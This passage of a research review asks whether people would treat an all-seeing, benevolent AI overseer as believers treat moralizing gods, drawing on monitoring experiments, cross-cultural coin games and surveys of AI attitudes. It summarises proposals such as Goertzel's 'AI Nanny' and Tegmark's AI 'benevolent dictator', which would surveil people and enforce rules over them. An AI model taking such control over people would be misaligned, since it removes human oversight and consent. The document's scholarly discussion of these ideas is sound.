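# Would people respond to a watchful, benevolent AI as they respond to moralizing gods?

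## The comparison and how it can be tested

Many religions describe gods who see what people do, care how they treat one another, and punish or reward them for it. Researchers call these moralizing gods, and since the early 2000s psychologists and anthropologists have run experiments to test whether belief in them makes people more honest or generous. More recently, a few writers on technology have imagined a similar artificial intelligence, which would observe nearly everything people do, judge it morally, be able to act on its judgement, and mean them well. This report uses "watchful benevolent AI" for a machine that people believe has all these traits. No such machine exists, and whether people would respond to one as believers respond to their gods is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

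Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street, with cash and the owner's address inside, may well return it if they believe a god is watching. They may well also return it if they believe instead that an AI is watching through street cameras and their phone, and that it wants the owner to have the money back. But with the AI watching, they might return it grudgingly or leave their phone at home next time, and counting returned wallets would not reveal that difference.

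Researchers have tested honesty with "lost" wallets, though without involving gods or AI. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a team led by Cohn handed in more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. The share of recipients who contacted the owner ranged from 7 to 76 percent by country. People reported a wallet more often when it held money, and a follow-up survey in three countries linked this to a dislike of looking like a thief, which is a worry about how one appears to others. China had the lowest rate, 7 percent, in a design that asked people to send an email. When Hung and colleagues put a code for the messaging app WeChat on 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, the reporting rate was 59.3 percent. They warn against comparing the two figures directly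 because the designs differ in other ways too. Still, the reporting rate may partly reflect whether people use email, not just how honest they are.

### From belief to restraint

Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, define moralizing gods as gods and spirits who monitor people, punish them, and care about breaches of the norms for how people treat each other. A god can have one of these traits without the others, so researchers measure them separately. The questionnaire in the *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* has yes-or-no items on whether a named god ever punishes people for their behaviour and whether it can influence what happens to them after death. To measure moral concern, Bendixen and colleagues asked people to list what angers the god, then calculated the proportion of the list that involved helping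 or harming others.

The supernatural monitoring hypothesis is the claim that people behave better when they think of a god because they feel watched. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A person believes in a watcher, and the watcher comes to mind at the moment of temptation.
2. The person feels observed.
3. The person expects bad behaviour to cost something, either reputation or a punishment.
4. The person holds back from cheating, or gives more.

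Theorists disagree about the third step. In *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality*, Saleam and Moustafa (2016) tie the monitoring hypothesis to reputation: observers can tell others what they saw, so people behave well to protect their good name. They also discuss a hypothesis that emphasizes supernatural punishment, meaning harm that believers expect a god or spirit to inflict on wrongdoers, in this life or after it. Both could be true, but whether a machine could have the same effect depends on which matters more. A sufficiently well-known network of cameras might make people feel observed, but no engineer can supply the fear of hell.

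Some direct evidence supports the step from belief to feeling observed. *Like a camera in the sky?* (Gervais and Norenzayan, 2012) measured public self-awareness (attention to how one appears to others) and socially desirable responding (giving implausibly flattering answers about oneself). Among believers, thinking about God raised public self-awareness about as much as thinking about how other people see them. A subtler reminder of God raised both measures. These measures cover only how people feel and describe themselves, so they don't test the last step, whether people actually restrain their behavior.

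Real cameras may add less to the feeling of being watched than one would guess. In the *Big brother* experiment, every participant who worked under visible surveillance knew about it, yet 24 of 26 rated the feeling of observation as only mild. In the comparison group, which had no visible cameras, 18 of 24 also reported at least a mild feeling that someone was watching. The groups were small, but people apparently feel somewhat watched even when no cameras are visible.

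The watcher also does not have to be a god. Shariff and Norenzayan describe an experiment in which three-year-olds were less inclined to open a forbidden box after hearing that an invisible "Princess Alice" was in the room. In another, students cheated less on a computer task after hearing that someone had seen a dead student's ghost in the room. Neither story involved scripture or a threat of damnation, which mildly supports the idea that an AI would have the same effect.

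### Who has imagined an AI guardian

The best-known proposal is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny". *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) outlines a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. Its fixed goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threaten its mission, and handing over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. The system was meant to give humanity more time before the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny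 to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

Critics have mostly asked whether anyone could build a nanny AI safely. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that doing so would require solving most of the problems that a fully friendly superintelligence poses. How people would respond to a nanny AI has received less attention. Goertzel's own reaction is one data point. He admits that much of his personality rebels against the idea, but he defends it anyway, as he defends government. The AI he proposes is meant to guard against catastrophe, and none of its listed goals concerns everyday honesty.

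Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) contains two scenarios that come closer, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes. The "protector god" is an essentially all-knowing and all-powerful AI that increases human happiness while hiding so well that many people doubt it exists. People who do not believe the AI exists will not feel watched by it. The "benevolent dictator" is a better match for a moralizing god because everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Most people in that scenario approve of the AI, but the scenario assumes this response and so cannot show how people would actually respond.

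Some technology executives expect people to behave well when watched by AI far less capable than a superintelligence. In June 2026 Peter Diamandis, founder of the Xprize Foundation, predicted in *Visibility, Transparency & Trust* a world in which AI can read sensor data and no one can hide. *Xprize Founder Insists All the New Tech That's Surveilling Humans Makes Us* (Novak, 2026) reports that he cites studies of police body cameras to argue that people behave better under observation. Diamandis adds that transparency builds trust only when it is mutual, and Novak replies that nothing in the technology ensures that the powerful are watched too. The claim that observation improves behaviour also appears in the psychology of religion, where the first principle in the Religious Studies Project's *An Outline of Norenzayan’s ‘Big Gods’* is that "watched people are nice people". Novak also quotes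 Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, who said in 2024 that citizens would be on their best behaviour "because we are constantly recording and reporting everything". Ellison's "we" refers to people running the surveillance, and most people's idea of God includes no such operators.

### Where a god and a machine may differ

A watchful AI and a moralizing god can differ in seven ways: human ownership, knowledge of people's thoughts, certainty of detection, power to punish, moral concern, visible errors, and whether people themselves accepted the watcher.

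Gervais and Norenzayan note that believers describe a God who perceives thoughts as well as actions. Such a god would know that someone who returned a lost wallet had been tempted to keep it, whereas an AI would have to guess from signs such as hesitation. Uyar (2024) suggests in *ASI as the New God* that brain implants could one day narrow this gap. People also may not credit an AI with an all-seeing god's ability to detect every action. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), European and American participants rated AI traffic surveillance as less capable and riskier than conventional surveillance, and Chinese participants did not rate it as significantly more capable.

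A watchful AI would punish differently from a god. Believers expect gods to punish through illness, failed harvests or suffering after death, so they can rarely establish that a punishment did not come. An AI would presumably punish by issuing fines, locking doors or calling the police. Someone who keeps a wallet they found and hears nothing for a month therefore has some evidence that the AI did not detect the act or does not punish it.

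Moral concern may be harder for a machine to convey than power. Participants in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 on average, a little below the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale. Visible errors could lower that opinion further, since anyone the system wrongly accuses can show others the mistake. However, Uyar thinks people might excuse even terrible decisions by a superintelligence with a long record of success, just as believers usually assume that a disaster serves a greater good and don't conclude that God is unkind. The traffic survey shows little sign of such faith, but it concerned road cameras, not a machine with a record of ending wars.

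The questionnaire in *Suspicious of AI?* contained five statements that described AI itself as a conspirator and five that described humans as the conspirators, for example governments and companies using AI to monitor people. Agreement with the two sets had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who distrust AI therefore tend to distrust whoever is behind it, and it may not be possible to study one attitude without the other.

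The last feature is acceptance. Some people choose their religion and many grow into it, but an employer or a city can install an AI without asking anyone. Saleam and Moustafa cite a study of more than 70 countries in which religious people were more likely to belong to charitable organisations. The link was strongest where neither law nor social pressure enforced religious morals. The proposed explanation was that people commit more to values they feel they have chosen. This is a correlation, and other differences between countries could explain it. If the proposed explanation is right, though, an AI that nobody agreed to would start at a disadvantage.

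### Four responses and how to measure them

Compliance means doing what the watcher wants when one could do otherwise. Researchers measure it by what people do, such as giving away coins, returning wallets or not making false claims. Much of this is prosocial behaviour, which benefits others at some cost to oneself. McKay and Whitehouse (2014), in *Religion and Morality*, object that the term is usually used in a way that sounds too benign, because an act that helps one's own group can harm outsiders or a member who broke a rule. Informing on a neighbour to an AI would raise the same problem.

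Resentment is the feeling that being watched is itself a wrong or an insult, and it is usually measured with questionnaires about anger, unfairness and privacy. Defiance is acting on that feeling by deliberately breaking the rule, covering the camera, feeding the system false data, or quitting. Reactance is the psychological term for the urge to resist, or to do the opposite of what they are told, that people have when they feel they are losing their freedom. It can produce resentment alone or defiance as well.

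Researchers need two measures of trust, because people can trust the watcher or one another. To measure trust in the watcher, they ask how far people would rely on its judgement. The participants who doubted the moral future of computers were also fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.38 out of 5. To measure trust in other people, researchers can use the trust game, in which one player sends money to a second, the experimenter increases the sum, and the second decides how much to send back.

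People can comply while feeling resentful, so researchers who measure only conduct may report success even as anger grows. If they measure only attitudes, they may predict a revolt that doesn't happen.

### The experimental tools

In the dictator game, one person divides money between themselves and a stranger who has no say. Bendixen and colleagues gave players 10 coins to split. In one version, players split them between themselves and an anonymous, distant member of their own religion. The stranger cannot retaliate, so fear of the stranger does not explain a generous split.

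In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If all four give everything, each ends with 20 coins. If one gives nothing while the others give everything, that player ends with 25, and a watcher would have to overcome this temptation to hold back.

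Priming means exposing people to a concept before a task to see whether it changes what they do. A prime can be explicit, such as a request to think about God, or implicit, meaning that people are not meant to notice it, such as religious words scattered through a puzzle.

An effect size, written *d* or *g*, gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An effect size can also compare an average with a fixed point. The average of 2.62 for moral intelligence is 0.38 below the midpoint, and dividing 0.38 by the standard deviation of 1.29 gives roughly 0.29, a small effect.

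Studies that find an effect get published more easily than studies that find none, so the average published effect tends to be too large. Statistical methods for correcting this publication bias can give different results. Saleam and Moustafa describe a reanalysis of religious priming studies in which the effect was robust after one correction but not after another.

A preregistered replication avoids part of that problem. Before collecting data to repeat an earlier study, researchers publicly commit to their methods and analysis, so they cannot try several analyses and keep the one that gives the result they want.

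No experiment has used these tools on the whole question. A full test would need people who sincerely believe in an all-seeing and well-meaning AI, a comparable group who believe in a moralizing god, temptations that matter to both, and enough months for resentment to develop. Experimenters cannot assign people a belief in a god, and they have no such AI to show participants. Even a laboratory game with an AI overseer tests only a small part of the question, so the answer has to come from partial cases. Studies of religion involve a watcher who is believed to see everything but is not a machine. In studies of algorithmic surveillance, software monitors and evaluates people without a human deciding each case, but it sees only part of their lives and may judge their output more than their morals.

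## Do people picture an all-seeing machine as they picture a god?

People can believe that a watcher knows everything without associating that watcher with morality. In 2012 the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues looked for this association by timing people's answers to questions about what various watchers know. Some questions concerned "socially strategic" knowledge, meaning information that affects how people deal with one another, such as who has cheated or stolen. Others concerned facts of no social importance. For example, "Does God know that Ann took the wallet?" would be a moral question, and "Does God know how many coins are in the wallet?" would be a trivial one. A watcher who knows everything knows both, so people relying only on that belief should have no reason to answer one faster than the other. If they still answer the moral questions faster, they probably associate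 that watcher most readily with moral knowledge.

The experiments asked people about God, Santa Claus, a fictional government that kept people under surveillance, and all-knowing aliens who never interfered. People answered moral questions faster than trivial ones only when the watcher could punish. They were faster when the questions were about God, Santa Claus or the government, but not when they were about the aliens.

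The government is the most useful comparison for AI because people linked it with moral knowledge even though it isn't supernatural. They would presumably make the same link with a machine if they believed it could punish them. An AI that recorded everything but never acted would be closer to the aliens. Someone who pockets a found wallet might agree, if asked, that such an AI knows about it, but might not think of the AI while deciding whether to keep the money. This predicts weak compliance with an AI that only observes. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments timed people's answers and did not tempt anyone to cheat. The four watchers also differed in moral concern and in how supernatural they were, so the power to punish may not explain the whole pattern.

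People can think of a watcher without feeling observed. Gervais and Norenzayan's experiments showed that thoughts of God make believers more aware of how they appear to others. They also tested unbelievers. The experimenters counted flattering answers, such as denying that people who ask for favours are ever irritating (Patheos, *People say they're good if they think God is watching*, 2012). Believers tended not to give such answers unless they were first reminded of God. Without a reminder, unbelievers gave more of them than believers did, and reminding them of God made no difference.

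So a reminder of a watcher may work only on people who think the watcher exists. That would be a disadvantage for an AI that people regard as science fiction, but its owners, unlike priests, could show doubters footage of what it had seen.

Thinking about God can also affect people who do not believe. According to Eurasia Review's *God's Sway On Our Self-Awareness*, the psychologist Michael Kitchens found that thinking about God made believers and unbelievers more attentive to their private inner selves than thinking about a best friend or themselves did. Attention to one's own thoughts is different from a sense of being observed, and it may come partly from a long tradition of describing God as a judge of hearts, a tradition AI lacks.

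### Moral concern

People often credit gods with more interest in morality than their religion teaches. According to a British Psychological Society summary, Purzycki surveyed 88 Christians at the University of Connecticut and 88 ethnic Tyvans in southern Siberia. The Christians said that God knows everything, but when they rated God's knowledge of 50 particular matters, they gave higher ratings for moral matters than for others. Purzycki predicted a similar bias even among people whose religion describes its gods as indifferent to human behavior.

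Purzycki, Willard and colleagues, in *The moralization bias of gods' minds*, tested this prediction with 2,228 people at 15 field sites. They asked whether local deities care about punishing theft, murder and deceit, and people said yes more often than chance. The result held after the researchers took account of people's beliefs about explicitly moral gods. The Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, saw two of their deities as morally interested, and the researchers found no evidence that the idea came from direct contact with missionaries.

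The researchers propose that people model the minds of gods on human minds. Since people expect other humans to care about theft and murder, they expect gods to care too. If this is right, it should extend to any watcher that seems to have a humanlike mind. People who think of an AI as something like a person would assume, without being told, that it minds when they steal, while those who think of it as a calculator would not. The fifteen-site study did not include machines, but it would be easy to ask the same questions about one.

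### What people compare AI to

The largest body of evidence on how people picture AI comes from Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*. They asked about 1,000 Americans a month, for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the phrase "AI is like". They removed answers that an AI had probably written and sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into groups, using software and their own reading. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10 percent each, followed by search engines at 9 percent.

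Only 141 answers, about 1 percent, compared AI to a god. Another 4 percent mentioned genies, wizards or fortune-tellers, and just under 1 percent chose figures from folklore such as a fairy godmother. Together, these supernatural groups made up about 6 percent of answers. The question asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which may have steered people towards machinery. God metaphors became more common during the survey, which ended more than two years ago, so their share may be higher now.

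People who compared AI to a god were mostly thinking of its knowledge. One participant wrote that AI is like a god "because It knows everything". Another compared AI to a deity that can decide on a grand scale but said such systems "lack the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair for most". Cheng and colleagues summarize these comparisons as describing an omnipresent and all-knowing presence, and their summary doesn't mention punishment or moral concern. This fits the doubts people expressed in the modified Moral Turing Test about whether computers could ever surpass humans morally. An AI seen this way would be more like the aliens in the response-time experiments than like God.

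The image may be changing, though. The share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34 percent over the period. The metaphors' warmth (how friendly and caring they made AI sound) rose by 41 percent, while their competence (how capable they made it sound) fell by 8 percent. If people assume that humanlike minds care about morals, this trend would make it easier for them to see an AI as a moral judge. It would also make it easier to see an AI as well-meaning.

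People who compared AI to a god trusted it more and were more willing to use it, even after Cheng and colleagues accounted for age, gender, race, use of AI, and how warm and competent the metaphor made AI seem. This suggests that people who see a watchful AI as godlike would trust it more, but the evidence is weak. The 20 groups of metaphors together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in trust beyond what demographics and use of AI explained. Participants also wrote their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing "god" could have influenced their answers.

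Other researchers have found stronger associations between AI and gods by asking more directly. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues cite one study in which people associated robots and AI with gods more than with humans, and another in which people credited Google with a level of agency matched only by Christians' view of God. They argue that AI competes with gods for practical work. People have long turned to gods and shamans to predict the weather or cure the sick, and may need them less when a machine does these things.

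Across 68 countries surveyed between 2006 and 2019, religiosity fell by about 3 percent per decade in those with many industrial robots and hardly changed in those with few. In an experiment, 1,400 people read about three recent advances either in AI or in other sciences, and reading about AI lowered their religious conviction more. The country comparison accounted for wealth and for access to phones and electricity, but it cannot establish that robots caused the decline. Industrial robots also do not judge anyone's conduct. If AI takes over a god's practical work but not the moral supervision, a society could lose a moral watcher without replacing it.

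### Believing that a machine knows you

A watcher has to seem to know the person it watches. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people accept that an AI knows them. The 238 participants filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. They then received made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology.

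Participants found the AI's prediction fairly convincing. The reference group in the analysis rated its validity at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. So did people with stronger paranormal beliefs, with the highest scorers on that questionnaire rating the AI's prediction an estimated 1.6 points or so above the lowest scorers. A favourable attitude to AI had a similar effect. People who did well on trick questions and enjoyed thinking hard were no more sceptical than others.

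These results suggest that some people will believe an AI knows them deeply, whether or not it does. That would help an AI overseer secure compliance, since people cannot easily tell what it has missed. But in the same experiment, the half of participants who received an unfavourable prediction rated its validity 1.19 points lower than the others rated a favourable one. People who are happy to be told that an AI understands them may therefore stop believing it when it accuses them of something. However, a forecast of bad investments is much milder than an accusation of theft, and the experiment gave participants no reason to fear the AI.

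### Religious people and AI advice

In two preregistered surveys of 695 people in total, run in 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues found that Americans who are more religious ask chatbots for moral advice more often (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026). How often people prayed and attended services correlated with how often they sought this advice, at 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second. The link remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, income, social status and politics. Some believers have nevertheless objected to AI in a religious role. When the website Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024, a backlash led it to remove the clerical title within two days.

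Zheng and colleagues point out that chatbots have several godlike features. They seem to know almost everything, they are always available, they have no body, and people speak to them in private. These similarities could explain why believers consult chatbots, but in the survey they played a modest role at best. A general habit of asking for moral advice accounted for most of the link between being religious and consulting chatbots that the researchers could explain. Religious people also consulted 13 other sources more often, none of them religious or AI. Seeing chatbots as a moral authority accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the total link. Neither seeing them as humanlike nor a general respect for authority made a reliable contribution of its own.

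The link was also stronger among people who had good access to other sources of advice, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people turn to a chatbot because they lack a priest or friend to ask. Religious Americans seem to treat it as one of many advisers. A watchful AI would differ from an adviser people choose to consult, because it would judge them without being asked.

Surveys about fear suggest the opposite. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious also tended to see AI as a greater threat. The study examined possible reasons, including an aversion to "playing God" and the belief that God created humans in his image.

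The two findings can both be true, since a person can ask a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with a sister and still dread what AI will do to the world. Dread is probably the better guide to how people would react to an AI that watches them uninvited, and it suggests that devout people would resent it more than others would. That prediction is weak because none of these surveys described such an AI.

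*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported that when people had God in mind, they relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider an AI's. In eight preregistered experiments, 2,462 participants made choices about matters ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. They also reported that data on the use of automated financial advisers among 53,563 people in 21 countries were consistent with their results.

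Even if the effect is real, it does not show that people picture AI as a god. Karataş and Cutright tested one version of that idea, that God and AI seem alike because both are mysterious, and found no support for it. They suggest that people favor AI because they think less of other humans.

The effect is now in doubt. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. Their results were not statistically different from zero. The entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* in FORRT's online atlas of replications gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they cannot identify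 why the published effects may not have replicated.

Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the size of the effect could depend on whether participants followed the instructions for thinking about God and on how they already felt about AI. Either could matter, but an effect that disappears when another team follows the same steps is too unreliable to support a prediction about trust in an AI overseer.

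### Can a government fill a god's role?

If a secular power can do for people what a god does, a machine might too. Compensatory control theory offers one reason to think so. According to the theory, people dislike randomness and want to feel that they control their lives. When they lose that feeling, they can restore a sense of order by putting more faith in an outside power, such as a government or a God who intervenes in the world. An AI that visibly ran things could then meet the same need, and people would welcome it most when they felt helpless.

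In the 2008 experiment that launched the theory, Aaron Kay and colleagues asked some participants to recall an experience that weakened their sense of control and others to recall one that strengthened it. The first group then expressed stronger belief than the second in a God who controls events. The groups did not differ in this way when the questions described God as a creator, which suggested that people wanted order and not just comfort. However, each group had only nine people.

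Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, and Kay joined the team. Before collecting data, they pooled the earlier studies, and the combined result strongly favoured the theory. Their own experiment gave moderate to strong evidence that weakening people's sense of control does not increase their belief in a controlling God.

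The American data fit a weaker form of the theory. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, while the Dutch showed no such pattern. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the Dutch social safety net may leave less need for God as a source of security. If so, a state can take over part of a god's role. The correlation could have other causes, though, and it does not show whether people behave better for a power that reassures them. It is therefore more relevant to whether people would trust an AI guardian than to whether they would obey one.

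Experiments on generosity come closer to measuring compliance. Shariff and Norenzayan found that religious words raised giving at least as much as words about secular moral institutions. In *How prosocial behaviors are maintained in China* (2022), Sheng, Luo and colleagues asked whether reminders of Communist authority would have a similar effect in a largely atheist country. They reasoned that atheists would respond to the state as a watcher because it is their most powerful supervisor.

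They ran four studies with university students in south China:

- In the first, 398 students took part. Those who saw a three-minute video from a Communist Party congress said they were more willing to help others than those who saw a video about light or no video. The averages were 6.86, 6.46 and 6.26 on a 9-point scale.
- In the second, words flashed on a screen for 15 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice them consciously. Students who received Communist words averaged 4.47 for willingness to help, compared with 4.31 for Buddhist words and 3.74 for neutral ones.
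- In the third, students unscrambled sentences and then played a dictator game with 100 tokens. Those whose sentences contained Communist words gave away 20.85 tokens on average, and the others gave 15.50, a smallish effect (*d* = 0.34).
- In the fourth, people leaving a lecture on Marxism gave an average of 5.60 yuan to a charity, compared with 4.58 yuan after a lecture on physics.

The dictator game is the strongest evidence here, because the tokens were worth real money and no participant guessed the purpose of the sentences. The lecture study is much weaker, because students had chosen which lecture to attend and the averages include only people who donated. The second study found no significant difference between Buddhist and Communist words, but it measured what students said they would do in imaginary situations.

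None of the four studies measured whether students felt watched. To check that the video had worked, Sheng and colleagues asked how far students believed in the Communist Party's principles. The video covered the Party's history and achievements, and the lecture explained what Marxism is and why one should become a Marxist. The sample words that the researchers give, such as "red army" and "Marx", do not suggest surveillance either. Students may have given more because the reminders brought to mind an ideal of serving the people. The researchers acknowledge that their studies do not fully separate government supervision from Communist values. Reminders had a stronger effect on students with more empathy, which fits an explanation based on values at least as well as one based on supervision.

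The two explanations lead to different predictions for AI. If supervision produced the extra giving, people should also give more when they believe an AI is watching them. If the values produced it, an AI would need to stand for something people already admired, and it might not need to watch them. An experiment could test the two explanations by comparing the effects of words about inspection and words about service.

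## Coin games in fifteen societies and a retracted history of religion

A project that anthropologists and psychologists began in 2013 comes closer than the Chinese experiments to separating the effects of supervision and values. The researchers had people handle real money in private, then asked them what a particular god knows, whether it punishes people, and what angers it. If supervision drives fairness, people who believe in a more watchful and punishing god should treat strangers better. If values drive it, how much they think the god cares about people's treatment of one another should predict their fairness better.

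### Thirty coins and a die

The project's main tool was the random allocation game. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with sides in two colours, say black and white. Each cup belongs to a person. One might be the player's own and the other a stranger's. For each coin, the player thinks of a cup and then rolls the die. The player puts the coin into that cup if the die shows black and into the other cup if it shows white.

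Because the die is fair, an honest player should end with about half the coins, or 15, in each cup, no matter whom they hoped to favour. Nearly one honest player in five will get 18 or more coins in their own cup by luck, so such a result doesn't prove that a player cheated. Across 100 honest players, luck mostly cancels out, and the average should fall between about 14.5 and 15.5. If the average is 17, some of the players have almost certainly broken the rule, though nobody can tell which ones.

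A player can cheat by ignoring the die, or by rolling it, looking at the colour, and then deciding that they had been thinking of whichever cup suits them. A hidden camera would catch only the first trick, because the second happens in the player's head. A god who perceives thoughts would catch both. So even if belief in a god makes people play this game more honestly, belief in an AI that sees only behaviour might have less effect.

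### What players believed and what they did

In the first wave, 591 people played at eight sites. They included Hadza foragers, villagers on Marajó Island in Brazil, Hindus in Mauritius and Fiji, and Buddhists in Kyzyl, a city in southern Siberia. In one round, one cup belonged to the player and the other to an anonymous, distant member of the same religion. In another, one cup belonged to a local member of the religion and the other to a distant one, so the player could favour a neighbour but had nothing to gain.

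According to the *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, the stakes for all the games together came to about a day's local wage. The Hadza, who had little consistent use for cash, played for tokens worth about 227 grams of maize each. For players in Kyzyl, the stranger lived in an asbestos-mining town about four hours away by car.

Purzycki and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2016. People who described their god as more knowing and more punishing favoured themselves and their neighbours less when the other cup belonged to a distant fellow believer.

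The second wave added 1,637 people and seven more sites, in Kenya, India, Peru, Papua New Guinea, the Democratic Republic of Congo and elsewhere. Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019) analysed the combined sample of 2,228 in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*. They also had people play the dictator game, with 10 coins and two cups. They posted their predictions publicly before analysing the data.

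The researchers interviewed about 20 people at each site to choose the gods. They picked one god that people described as watching, punishing and caring about behaviour towards others, such as Shiva in Mauritius or the Christian God in Kananga, a Congolese city. Where they could, they also picked a local god or spirit with less of these qualities, such as a garden spirit on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu. After the games, players answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the moralizing god can and does watch people and punish them. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

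The table shows how much more players with a score of 1 gave to the second person named in each row than players with a score of 0 did, after the researchers accounted for other differences. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. An interval that includes 1 in the middle column, or 0 in the right-hand column, is compatible with no effect.

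| Whose cups | Random allocation game: odds that a coin goes to the second person, multiplied by | Dictator game: extra coins for the second person, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Player and distant fellow believer | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.49) | 1.25 (0.25 to 2.24) |
| Local and distant fellow believer | 1.22 (1.03 to 1.45) | 0.89 (0.07 to 1.70) |
| Player and member of another religion | 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | 1.23 (0.08 to 2.39) |
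| Distant fellow believer and member of another religion | 0.90 (0.66 to 1.24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to 0.54) |

If a player who doubts that their god watches or punishes anyone puts 14 of the 30 coins in the distant believer's cup, these odds imply that a similar player who is sure of both would put in almost 16. The difference is small, even though the two players are at opposite ends of the scale. At some sites the top score was also the most common, so many players there hardly differed in their beliefs.

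The dictator game result is more impressive because the game showed the same pattern even though nobody had played it in the first wave. For the random allocation game, Lang and colleagues pooled the new players with those from the first wave, so their estimate partly repeats the old finding.

Players also divided coins more evenly in the random allocation game than in the dictator game, even though cheating with the die was harder to detect than keeping coins openly. Lang and colleagues think this is because the random allocation game has a rule to follow, whereas a player can keep all 10 coins in the dictator game without breaking any rule. An AI overseer might also get more compliance by stating exactly what it requires than by relying on people's kindness.

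### Strangers of another religion

Lang and colleagues predicted that belief in a punishing god would make people fairer only to fellow believers. They reasoned that religious rules develop within a group and that dealing with outsiders who follow other rules is risky. They therefore expected the belief to make no difference when players divided coins between themselves and a member of another religion. They expected it to make players favor a distant fellow believer over an outsider when dividing coins between those two.

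In the random allocation game, players with more watchful and punishing gods followed the die no more reliably than others when an outsider stood to lose. But that comparison included only 261 people at seven sites, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the dictator game, such players gave outsiders more at their own expense, though the estimate became clearly positive only when the researchers adjusted for how close and similar the players felt to the other group.

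The evidence that punishing gods turn people against outsiders is weak too. When players divided coins between a fellow believer and an outsider, the estimates leaned towards the believer but were uncertain. In an exploratory analysis, belief in a more watchful and punishing god went with giving outsiders more at Christian sites and less elsewhere. Lang and colleagues suggest that religions seeking converts may encourage generosity to potential recruits, but they would need more sites to test this. They deliberately chose outside groups that were not in direct conflict with the players, so the results may not apply where groups are hostile.

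A watchful AI would have no congregation, and it might oversee people of every religion and none. That could lead them to treat a wider range of people fairly. But if people follow a watcher's rules mainly towards those they think it protects, the effect would depend heavily on whose AI they think it is. If one ethnic group regards the system as another group's property, it might do little to make the two groups treat each other fairly.

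### Why the coins cannot prove that belief did it

Lang and colleagues compared people who already held different beliefs about gods, and those people may have differed in other ways that affected how they played. Someone who is careful about rules might follow the die and also imagine a strict god, without either causing the other.

The researchers compared players with others at the same site, so differences between rich and poor places, or between Christian and Hindu ones, cannot explain the main result. They also accounted for age, sex, number of children, household size and worries about having enough food.

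Poverty seems an unlikely explanation for another reason. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* (Purzycki, Ross and colleagues, 2018) used the first-wave data to test a theory that comfortable people are drawn to moralistic religion. It found no reliable link between food security or education and how knowing, punishing or morally concerned people thought their gods were. If material comfort is unrelated to belief in a strict god, it can hardly explain the link between that belief and fair play. A scrupulous personality could still explain it, because the researchers did not control for personality.

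Another problem is that players answered questions about gods only after the games, so how they played could have affected their answers. Someone who had just slipped several extra coins into their own cup might have preferred to say that their god doesn't punish people, and someone who had played fairly might have found it easy to describe a strict god. But asking about gods first would have reminded everyone of God just before the test. People may also profess belief in punishing gods to keep others in line, a theory that is relevant to trust as well.

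The project included an experiment that could have settled the question. At some sites, the researchers randomly assigned people to play with a reminder of the moralizing god, the local god or a secular authority such as the police, or with no reminder. Some reminders were pictures on a tablecloth, and at a few sites people played inside a temple.

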